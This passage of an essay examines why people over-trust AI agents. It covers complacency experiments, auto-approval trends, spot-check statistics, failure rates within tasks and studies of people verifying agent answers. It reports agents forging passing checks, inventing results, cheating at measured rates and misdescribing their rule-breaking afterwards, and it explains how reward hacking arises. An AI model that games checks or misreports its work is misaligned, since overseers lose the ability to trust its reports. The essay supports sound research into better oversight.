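Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this result using what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and the view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way, but they don't settle on one while its behavior is still changing. On this explanation, people stop watching an automated system because it is predictable, even if it predictably fails often.

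The experiment also tested whether a breakdown restores monitoring. For the last 20 minutes the automation stopped working, so participants had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. The constant group improved but did not reach the level of the variable group. This result may not show the effect of a visible error, because no alarm signaled the breakdown and the green light stayed on. People who were hardly looking at the gauges had less chance of noticing the change.

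How well people catch failures also depends on how much else they have to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, whether reliability was constant or variable. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers had told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks while still supervising the automation. Merritt and colleagues conclude from this and later work that complacency is mainly a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones. Eye-tracking studies support this conclusion, because operators who missed failures had looked less at the automated display. Two attempts to solve the problem by putting that display in the middle of the screen failed.

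An office worker who starts an agent and then answers email is in a similar position to the participants in the flight simulation, except that she can still read the agent's trace an hour later, whereas a gauge pointer returns to the centre after ten seconds. But the experiments give little reason to expect that she will improve simply by using the agent more. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, finds complacency in both experts and beginners and reports that simple practice does not overcome it.

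### When people meet an error

In these gauge experiments, the automation failed at least twice every ten minutes, far more often than most people would tolerate from a product. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, gave participants only one failure to find in a session of about half an hour. When people had other tasks at the same time, fewer noticed the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early. Either fatigue or learning could explain this result, because by late in the session people had been watching for longer and had also seen a longer run of faultless performance.

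Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment gives some evidence of what people do after they notice an error. It mixed correct code, hidden defects and failures that a comment pointed out. When a task with a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came between the two, they fixed it in only 1 of 11.

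If this result is right, an obvious error makes people more careful for about one task, and a single success undoes the effect. The error seems to have briefly caught people's attention rather than taught them about reliability, because one correct result should restore only a little of the confidence that an error took away. However, the 11 cases came from six people, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. Across all the tasks, participants caught hidden defects about as often before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

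Showing participants their results after the first three tasks may have had a more lasting effect. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in that first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They ran extra checks in over 90% of cases in both rounds, but in the second round the checks produced evidence of the defect in 57% of cases, up from 42%, and participants were better at recognising what that evidence meant. One participant, who had believed all three of their solutions were fine, began to suspect traps after learning that one had failed.

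Every group received the feedback, so practice with the tasks may account for some of the improvement. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that checking always gets worse during a session. Participants' confidence on tasks with hidden defects hardly changed, averaging 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

Errors may have a different effect when they come before the person has formed an opinion of the system. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) examines how the order in which people see a system's correct and incorrect outputs affects their trust. Domain experts who saw errors early formed a poor first impression, which lowered their trust for the rest of the session. Experts who saw correct outputs first were better at adjusting their trust to what the system did later. Novices tended to rely on the system too much because they lacked the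 knowledge to recognise its errors. Earlier work by the same group also found that first impressions affect how much people rely on a system.

The timing of an error also affects whether the invoice user sees it. In January she checks every row, so she has a good chance of finding a wrong currency. By June the same mistake will probably be in a row she doesn't open. An agent that makes its first mistake in January may therefore get much closer supervision for the rest of the year than an equally reliable agent that makes its first mistake in June.

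*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) found a similar effect of early errors when AI systems supervised one another. The agents played repeated games in which they could pay a coin to verify a partner's answer or accept it and risk losing the game. They checked a partner with a reliable record far less than one with no history, but a single early failure largely prevented that drop. Language models are poor substitutes for people in many ways, but because they don't get tired or hurry to finish work, the study shows that a good record can reduce checking without either cause. It doesn't show how much of the decline in people comes from a good record.

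### Experienced users of a coding agent

Laboratory sessions last for hours at most, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on people who had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for up to several months. By default, the agent asked for permission before each action, but users could turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

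Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise the agent differently and have not necessarily given up oversight. New users who approve each action in advance have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, so their higher rate of interruptions may be a sign of active monitoring. This is plausible, since the rise in interruptions would be hard to explain if experienced users had stopped paying attention.

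But people interrupt for many reasons. When Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds. If the mix is similar for experienced users, only about a third of their additional interruptions were to correct or inform the agent. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would require more human input even if they didn't watch the agent more closely.

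The two percentages can't be added up into a total amount of supervision either, because one is a share of sessions and the other is a share of turns. New users who approved each action could object to any of dozens in a session, and a few more interruptions later might not make up for losing that chance. But those earlier approvals may have involved little checking, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

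The data don't show what people do after the agent has finished. A developer who moves to auto-approval may be inspecting more of the work than before if they used to click through every prompt and now read the finished code carefully, but is inspecting much less if they merge whatever comes out. The figures don't distinguish between these cases. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews suggest that developers do much of their checking at the end, but they don't show whether this increases with experience.

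Self-selection makes it hard to tell whether individual users change at all. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who use the tool that often may have differed from casual users from the start.

The share of users on auto-approval can rise even if nobody changes their behaviour. For example, among 100 new users, 20 might always use auto-approval and 80 might never use it. If 50 of the 80 find the constant prompts tiresome and give up on the product, 20 of the remaining 50 use auto-approval, and the rate has doubled from 20% to 40%. The real explanation is probably not this extreme, but researchers would have to follow the same users over time to find out how much of the increase comes from people changing. New users also start with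 manual approval by default, so some of the later change may be people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the beginning.

Another trend in the same report supports the idea that people allow the agent more freedom as they get used to it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (those at the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. These turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic's suggested explanations include a doubling of the number of users, so changes in turn length may partly reflect a change in who was using the product.

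Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there was less to correct. One would expect this if people were learning from the agent's record, but the number of interventions is a poor measure of attention because it can fall when the agent improves and rise when the work gets harder.

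Anthropic is cautious about applying its findings outside programming. Software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run, test and review it before release. Where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, the company expects people to move away from step-by-step approval more slowly or in a different way. The invoices fall between these two cases because anyone can compare a row with its invoice, but a wrong currency won't cause a visible failure in the spreadsheet.

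### Trusting the parts and trusting the whole

An agent that handles invoices may be excellent at reading scanned documents, copying numbers and adding up columns, but poor at converting currencies. Ideally, the user would judge its reliability at each task separately and check the currency conversions most.

Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, tested whether people keep separate opinions of each aid. Participants steered in a simulated flight task while monitoring several gauges, with automated aids to warn them of problems. Some aids were perfectly reliable and others were not. People who trust each aid separately should rely on the perfect ones and double-check the rest, while people who have one level of trust for the whole system should treat them all in much the same way.

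The results favoured system-wide trust. People treated a perfectly reliable aid much as they treated unreliable ones, so the failures of one aid apparently made people rely too little on another. For someone supervising an agent, the opposite mistake is more worrying: she might trust an unreliable part because another part works well. A person who extends her trust or distrust of one part to the others would be open to both mistakes, but the experiment mainly demonstrates the first. It doesn't show that people trust an agent's currency conversions because its arithmetic is good.

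People also seem able to judge an AI system's functions separately. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, one participant avoided asking the system to rewrite a whole plan, comparing it to "rolling a dice". Participants still rated the functions for merging and splitting steps as easy to use and fairly trustworthy. Forming separate opinions may have been easier than with Keller and Rice's gauges because each function had its own button and people could see what it had done to the plan.

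The invoice agent gives its user much less help in telling its operations apart. She presses one button and receives one spreadsheet, in which converted amounts look just like copied ones. She might not realise that currency conversion is a separate operation until it goes wrong. If people need visible boundaries between operations to trust each one separately, they are likely to judge such an agent as a whole, mostly by the operations it performs most often.

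### Errors too rare to notice

Even an attentive person with plenty of time who judges each function separately can come to trust an agent too much, because the errors she is looking for may be too rare to appear in the steps she checks.

*Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared two ways of learning about a gamble. Some participants read a description of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Others saw only two buttons, which they could press as often as they liked to sample the outcomes before making one choice that counted. They typically stopped after about 15 presses in total.

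One of the choices resembles deciding whether to check an agent's work. Participants could accept a certain loss of 3, like the small but certain effort of checking, or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2. Of the participants who read the probabilities, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by sampling. Most of those who sampled seemed to give the large loss less weight than its probability warranted.

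Small samples explain much of this. Someone who presses the risky button seven times has a 48% chance (0.9^7) of never seeing the large loss, and may reasonably think the gamble is harmless. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued in *"Decisions from Experience" = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory* that people respond to frequencies they have seen much as they respond to frequencies they read about, and that they misjudge the risk mostly because their samples are unrepresentative. Hertwig and colleagues thought people also gave more weight to the outcomes they saw last. On either account, a person who has rarely or never met an error acts as though errors were less likely than they are.

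The same calculation applies to invoices. Suppose the agent gets 2% of rows wrong at random, and a clerk checks five rows a month and catches every error in them. The chance that all 30 rows she checks in six months are correct is 0.98^30, or about 55%. If many clerks did this and each estimated the error rate from her own sample, their estimates would average about 2%, but more than half the clerks would estimate zero and the rest 3.3% or more.

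A clerk who has found an error is likely to inspect more rows, and the larger sample will soon give her a better estimate. A clerk who has found none has no obvious reason to inspect more and may start inspecting fewer, which makes her low estimate of the error rate harder to correct. Even if she keeps checking five rows a month, she can expect to inspect only one of the roughly eight wrong rows the agent produces in ten months.

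## What correct early steps show about later ones

When the invoice user finds five correct rows, how much she learns about the other 35 depends on why rows go wrong. If every error is a separate accident, five correct rows are very weak evidence about the rest, but if most errors come from one misunderstanding that affects the whole sheet, they can be good evidence that the agent avoided it. When she argued for approving the work, she assumed that the unseen rows were like the ones she saw, without distinguishing between these cases. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she notices every error in the rows she opens, although real people miss some.

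### Errors that are separate accidents

Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of getting each row wrong, regardless of what happened in the other rows, and the user knows this rate. The chance that all 35 unseen rows are right is 0.98^35, or about 49%, whether or not she has checked the first five. Before she checked them, the chance that all 40 rows were right was 0.98^40, or about 45%. It rose to 49% only because she now knows that those five are right.

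In practice she doesn't know the error rate, and five correct rows are only weak evidence of it. If the agent gets a share p of its rows wrong, the chance of five correct rows is (1 − p)^5. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit at 95% confidence to the highest p that would still produce five correct rows 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^5 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. Five correct rows therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, an agent that gets almost half its rows wrong. An agent that gets 13% wrong would pass this check half the time, and would leave an average of four or five wrong rows among the other 35.

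A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n checks without an error. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. With five rows it gives 60%, which is too high because p isn't small. If the user checks five rows a month for eight months and finds them all correct, the rule gives 3/40, or 7.5%, close to the exact limit of 7.2%. She still couldn't rule out that the agent gets one row in 14 wrong.

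An upper limit of 45% doesn't make an error rate near 45% likely. Few firms would keep using an agent that made so many errors, and the user may have good reasons to expect far fewer. But those reasons have to come from something other than the five rows, such as earlier batches or her colleagues' experience.

### Errors with a common cause

An early check is more informative when one mistake can spoil many rows. Suppose the firm wants each amount after any discount, but the agent may have misread this as the price before discount. There is a 70% chance that it read the instruction correctly and gets 0.5% of rows wrong, and a 30% chance that it misread the instruction and gets 30% of rows wrong, because about that many invoices carry a discount.

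In 1,000 jobs like this, the agent would understand the instruction in 700 and misread it in 300. The first five rows would all be correct in about 683 of the 700 jobs it understood (0.995^5 is 97.5%), but in only about 50 of the 300 it misread (0.7^5 is 16.8%). The agent therefore understood the instruction in 683 of the 733 jobs that begin with five correct rows, or 93%.

The chance that the other 35 rows are all correct also rises. That chance is 0.995^35, or 84%, if the agent understood the instruction, and practically zero if the agent misread it. The user should therefore have put it at 70% of 84%, or 59%, before checking, and should put it at 93% of 84%, or 78%, afterwards.

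Further checks of this kind soon stop helping. After ten correct rows, it would be 99% likely that the agent had understood. But even if the user were certain of this, there would still be a 16% chance of at least one accidental error in 35 unseen rows.

The result also depends on which rows she opens. Suppose the agent might have misunderstood only foreign currencies, and the first five invoices were all in euros. The agent would be equally likely to get those five rows right whether or not it knew how to handle kronor, so finding them correct would leave the chance that it understood at 70%, and the chance that the other 35 rows were right at 59%. Opening row 31 would be more useful than opening the first 30.

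There is good evidence that common causes matter for real agents. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data on repeated attempts at the same tasks. An agent's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the outcomes were independent. Success therefore depends a good deal on factors that stay the same across attempts, such as whether the agent can do that kind of task at all.

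Sometimes the common cause is the assignment itself. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In ten of them, the failure began when a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the team never received the real question. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier classification that attributed 42% of failures in such systems to specification problems, such as ambiguous prompts and badly defined roles. A user can catch a substituted task by comparing almost any early step with her original request, but she may miss it if she checks only whether the steps agree with one another.

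### Errors that come late in the sheet

Suppose the sheet has four wrong rows, all in the second half. This could easily happen if someone sorted the pile with the regular domestic suppliers first and the foreign ones last. A user who checks only the first five rows will catch none of the errors, however carefully she reads.

If she picks five rows at random instead, the chance that the first is correct is 36/40, the chance that the second is also correct is 35/39, and so on. The chance that all five are correct is 36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36, or about 57%, so she has a 43% chance of opening at least one wrong row. That chance isn't especially good, but opening five random rows takes no longer than opening the first five.

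With a random choice of rows, her chance of catching at least one error is 43% wherever the four errors are. Checking the first five rows would work as well if the order of the pile were unrelated to how hard the invoices were to copy. If she suspected that the errors were in the second half and picked all five rows there, her chance would rise to 72% if she was right, but fall to zero if they were all in the first half. A random choice protects her when she doesn't know where the errors are. Whether she needs that protection depends on whether agents make more mistakes later in a task.

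### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The simplest answer is that agents are equally likely to fail at any point. Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that this roughly explained METR's early results. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing for every minute that a person would need to do the work. Each agent therefore has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

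The same rule applies to steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent that gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a success rate of s. At 98% accuracy per step, the success rate falls to 50% after about 34 steps, so the invoice user's 35 unchecked rows are about one half-life. At 99% accuracy, the half-life is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693.

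If the error rate is constant, correct early steps don't make later ones more likely to be correct. Suppose the user of the one-hour agent checks the first half of a two-hour task and finds it correct. The chance that the whole task is right rises from 25% to 50% because the first half is now known to be correct, but the chance of an error in the second hour is still 50%.

A constant failure rate does not fit the data well. If the rate were constant, the longest task an agent can complete 80% of the time would be about a third as long as the longest it can complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which presents the METR results that Ord used, finds that it is only a quarter to a sixth as long. Agents therefore failed more often on short tasks than a constant rate would predict from their results on long ones.

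Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. Its parameter k is 1 if the failure rate is constant, below 1 if the rate falls during a task and above 1 if it rises. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6.

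This would help someone who checks early steps. Suppose the agent completes a task half the time. If k is 0.6 and the first half of the work is correct, the second half has a 79% chance of being correct too, compared with 71% if the rate is constant.

### Easy tasks and safe endings

Zhao argues that METR's curve can't show whether the failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

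Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. At the first step, 5.5% of tasks fail. After 20 steps, 82% of the easy tasks but only 12% of the hard ones have not failed, so most of the remaining tasks are easy. At the next step, 2.2% of the remaining tasks fail. The overall failure rate has more than halved, even though each task's chance of failure per step is unchanged.

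The explanation matters to someone deciding whether to stop checking. If tasks differ in difficulty, a good start is evidence that this task is easy, just as five correct rows were evidence that the agent had understood the instruction about discounts. But a user who gives the agent the same job every month already has a fair idea of how hard it is, so she learns little from another good start. For her, the later steps are safer than the earlier ones only if the failure rate really falls during the task.

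Zhao uses repeated attempts to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate within a task is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is just as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour version of it. If the rate falls as the work goes on, the two-hour task should be easier, because failure is less likely in its second hour than in the first hour of a new attempt. If the rate rises, the two-hour task should be harder.

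In two public releases of METR's data, there was no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older release, the results for the five most capable models pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way showed a rise, but none of the ten leading models did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

Even the results that favour a rising rate have another possible explanation. METR doesn't give agents the same task at two lengths, so Zhao has to compare different tasks. Tasks that take people two hours may be more than twice as hard for agents as tasks that take one, even if no step is riskier because it comes late. Zhao's analysis also assumes that task difficulty is distributed the same way at every length. The analysis is a good reason not to rely on Hamilton's result, but only weak evidence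 that late steps are riskier.

### When earlier mistakes cause more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues had models repeat the same small operation, which avoids comparing tasks of different difficulty. They supplied a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

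All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. Accuracy at each turn also fell as the task went on, so errors weren't just accumulating at a constant rate.

Either the growing length of the conversation or the models' own earlier mistakes could have caused this decline. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes they made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue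 with another error.

If an agent worsens in this way, its first few steps are its most reliable. Suppose its chance of error is 0.1% in the first row, 0.2% in the second and so on, up to 4% in row 40. The average is about 2%, as in the example with separate accidents. A user who checks the first five rows will find them all correct 98.5% of the time, but the chance that the other 35 are all correct is only 44%. Checking the last five rows instead would reveal an error in about 18% of batches.

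Newer models may not have this problem. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Most current agents use models that reason this way. However, the result comes from one family of models on an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers when reasoning. An agent repairing a program or planning a trip usually has to refer back to its earlier work.

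Sinha and colleagues also tried two remedies. Models that do not reason before answering did better when they saw only the most recent turns, because fewer old mistakes were visible. This works only when the task doesn't depend on earlier turns. Telling models to recheck their total at every turn gave mixed results. Gemma3 models that wrote out their working became more accurate at first, but the extra text filled their context window and their accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering barely improved.

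### Where agents go wrong in a chain

When steps depend on earlier ones, as in the trip booked around a wrong date, a mistake can spoil those that follow even if the agent carries them out as accurately as before.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues' *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) measured how strongly errors follow one another. The researchers collected 2,518 runs by agents doing software engineering, working in a computer terminal or analysing biological data. Annotators marked the first step that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and that took the agent off any route to a solution. For the software and terminal runs, the researchers also had labels for every other step.

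In software engineering tasks, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This may be partly self-conditioning, where a model makes more errors because its earlier errors are in its context. But building on a faulty file or a false assumption would produce the same pattern, and some runs are harder throughout. The labels can't separate these causes. The agents used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so current agents may have lower error rates.

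These figures give a rough idea of how many steps ahead a correct step is informative. If the chance of an error in the terminal runs depended only on whether the previous step was correct, about 11% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. The chance of an error is 5.3% on the first step after a correct one, but it would rise to 8.1% on the second and 10.8% on the fifth, where the earlier correct step would make almost no difference. A correct step would be informative for longer if it were also evidence that the agent had understood the task.

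Rahman and colleagues also report where the first mistakes occurred. In failed software runs, which had a median length of 23 steps, the median first mistake came at step 14. In failed terminal runs, which had a median length of 24 steps, it came at step 7. A user who inspected only the first five steps would therefore have found no mistake in at least half of the failed runs of either kind. In the biological analyses, which were much shorter, the median first mistake came between steps 2 and 3, but only 38 of these runs failed.

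Wang and colleagues found that mistakes came earlier in their multi-agent systems. The median fault began 18% of the way through the run, which is the sixth step of a 33-step run. The failure became visible a median of another 67% of the run later. An AI model annotated the faults, and the researchers had no human annotators to compare it with, although its choice was within one step of an existing human label in 59% of cases. The two studies also measure slightly different things, because Wang and colleagues trace a failure back to its earliest cause, which may be a false belief in a plan that the agent acts on only later.

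If faults begin early, checking the start of a chain is more useful than the constant-rate model suggests. Suppose an agent fails in half its runs, and half of those failures begin in the first fifth of the work. Out of 100 runs, 25 go wrong in the first fifth, 25 go wrong later and 50 succeed. If the user finds the first fifth correct, she can rule out the 25 early failures, so the chance of success is 50 out of 75, or 67%. With a constant failure rate, it would be 57%.

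To benefit from checking early steps, a person has to look for the kind of mistake that agents make early. Reasoning and planning errors make up 46% of first mistakes in Rahman and colleagues' data but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, make up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Someone who only checks whether each early command worked may miss the false assumption that led to it.

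Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. They recovered much more often in software engineering (72%) than in terminal work (19%), probably because they could use failing tests and error messages to work out what to fix. Rahman and colleagues consider this comparison between kinds of work tentative. In about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually with no single decisive mistake, so there may have been no early step that a user could have identified as wrong.

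The last step is also an unreliable sign of whether a run succeeded. In about 84% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct by itself. A user who read only the first few steps and the last one would often see nothing wrong in a failed run.

### Shortcuts that look like success

Agents also take shortcuts and present the result as finished work. Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a completed run or forged a passing check. These shortcuts were most common in open-ended scientific tasks, where no automatic test would expose them.

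Agents invent results where the real work is difficult, so correct results on easy steps are poor evidence that later ones aren't invented. Suppose an agent is entering amounts from 40 invoices, and the last ten are too badly scanned to read. It copies the first 30 correctly and makes up plausible amounts for the rest. A user who checks the first five rows will find no errors. Five rows chosen at random would include at least one invented amount 78% of the time, but the user would still have to open the scan to notice, because the amount itself looks normal.

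How often agents cheat varies widely between models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published rates across 25 test scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A clean record with one of these models is therefore little reason to trust another, even if the same feature of a product uses both.

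Gray Swan recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent met 20 opportunities and cheated independently at each, a rate of 0.8% would give a 15% chance of cheating at least once, and a rate of 4.1% would give a 57% chance. Real opportunities are probably neither independent nor as tempting as those in a test, so these figures only illustrate how quickly a small rate adds up.

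Gray Swan explains that models often learn this behavior in training. If the reward depends only on a test, a model may learn to satisfy the test and leave the real work undone. Partial checks could have the same effect. If developers trained an agent on the approval of users who opened only the first five rows, the training would reward correct rows at the top but would not discourage invented ones further down.

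Asking the agent about the steps the user hasn't seen may not help her either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all of them broke the rules to reach their goals. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time when researchers asked them about it afterwards. To find the cheating, the institute used an automated monitor that read each model's full sequence of reasoning and actions. It still treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

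## Looking at a step and missing its error

Experiments show that people often look directly at a faulty result, or at the evidence against it, and accept it anyway. The calculations about early rows rest on the assumption that the invoice user notices every error in the rows she opens, and so does her argument that she would have noticed if any of her five rows had been wrong.

### Coverage times detection

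Suppose one of the 40 rows is wrong, and the user opens five at random and notices 60% of the errors she looks at. Her chance of catching the error is coverage times the detection rate, or 12.5% × 60% = 7.5%, so she would approve the sheet with the error in it 92.5% of the time.

When she checks so few rows, checking additional ones helps more than reading each one more carefully. Reading the five rows perfectly would raise her chance of catching the error to only 12.5%, while checking nine with her usual attention would raise it to 13.5%.

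A low detection rate also makes a clean check less informative. If four of the 40 rows are wrong, a user who opens five at random and notices 60% of errors has a 27% chance of catching at least one, compared with 43% for a user who notices every error. If 40 rows checked over eight months all look correct, the upper limit on the agent's error rate is 7.2% with perfect detection, but 12% (7.2%/0.6) when the user notices 60% of errors.

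A person can miss an error because she never looked at it or because she looked and didn't notice it. Eye tracking can distinguish the two. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites research in which radiologists missed as many as 30% of cancers, and in more than a third of those misses they had never looked at the area around the cancer. Suppose, in round numbers, that radiologists miss 30 of 100 cancers and never look at ten of them. They then detect 70 of the 90 they look at, or 78%. If they looked at all 100 and detected them at the same rate, they would still miss 22.

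### A guessed ticket price

The most direct evidence about people checking AI agents comes from three studies of Magentic-UI by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. It had to add a pizza to a cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe website, and work out how much a family of four that visits the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save by buying annual passes. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again.

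Even with participants' help, the result was wrong in one of nine completed pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of 12 aquarium calculations. In the aquarium task, the agent's most common mistake was to estimate the price of a youth ticket when it could not find it. This happened in six cases. Participants noticed in three of them, but none of those three then found the right answer.

Three out of six is a rough detection rate, from far too few people to generalise. The ten wrong totals can't be used this way, because a total can stay wrong after the user has spotted the problem. For example, the aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the participants who noticed the estimate disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price.

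Some participants also noticed problems and let them pass. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Settling for five recipes is a reasonable preference, but the first participant relied on the agent despite a doubt, and being better at spotting errors would not have prevented that.

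### When the process looks reasonable

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tested whether a better summary would help people find errors. Twelve participants, eight of whom had taken part before, looked at tasks the agent had finished and decided whether each answer was correct. They could also say they had too little information to tell, which counted as correct on some tasks.

Participants used three designs. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation design gave a short explanation of the answer with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. With each design, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one.

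| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. The specification looks much better than the flowchart, but each design had its own tasks, so its errors may have been easier to find. Participants also spent longer with the specification and went back to the agent's full trace more often. The researchers made all the summaries by hand.

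Half of the participants justified accepting at least one wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

A reasonable process is weak evidence that the result is correct, because an agent that made a mistake would usually show the same process. To work out the cost of a museum visit, an agent should open the museum's website, find the ticket prices and multiply them by the number of visitors. It follows the same steps if it reads the line below the right one in the price list, so a flowchart box labelled "find ticket price" looks the same in both cases.

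Looking at the process does help when the agent has left out a step. In one task, the agent had to find reviews by people with children. A participant correctly rejected its answer because it had never read the reviews to check whether the reviewers had children. Someone reviewing a flowchart can catch an omission like this, but will probably overlook an error within a step that belongs there.

Other participants accepted wrong answers because the summary came with evidence. One wrote that it showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". This standard is sensible, but it can't reveal errors in criteria the person hasn't thought of. Participants also skipped some screenshots when several supported the same point, and some missed relevant information but believed they had checked thoroughly.

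### More confidence and the same misses

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the specification and tested it with 12 new participants. The interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant parts of the trace. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per task.

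Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface, or 35 and 37 out of 48. The published averages imply that this small gain came entirely from accepting two right answers that they had rejected with the ordinary trace. With either interface, they caught 54% of the wrong answers and accepted the other 11 of 24.

Participants correctly rejected answers faster with the new interface, taking an average of 230 seconds compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.82 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.64.

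People use their doubts to decide what to recheck. With the ordinary trace, participants were more confident on average in the right answers they accepted (5.05) than in the wrong ones (3.64). With the new interface, the corresponding averages were 4.71 and 4.82. Rechecking the answers they doubted would have given users some chance of finding their mistakes with the ordinary trace, but their doubts would have been almost no help with the new interface.

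The green ticks beside the requirements may explain part of the increase. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement received a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A participant who saw the tick and then read the agent's statement was seeing the same claim twice, although the repetition looked like confirmation.

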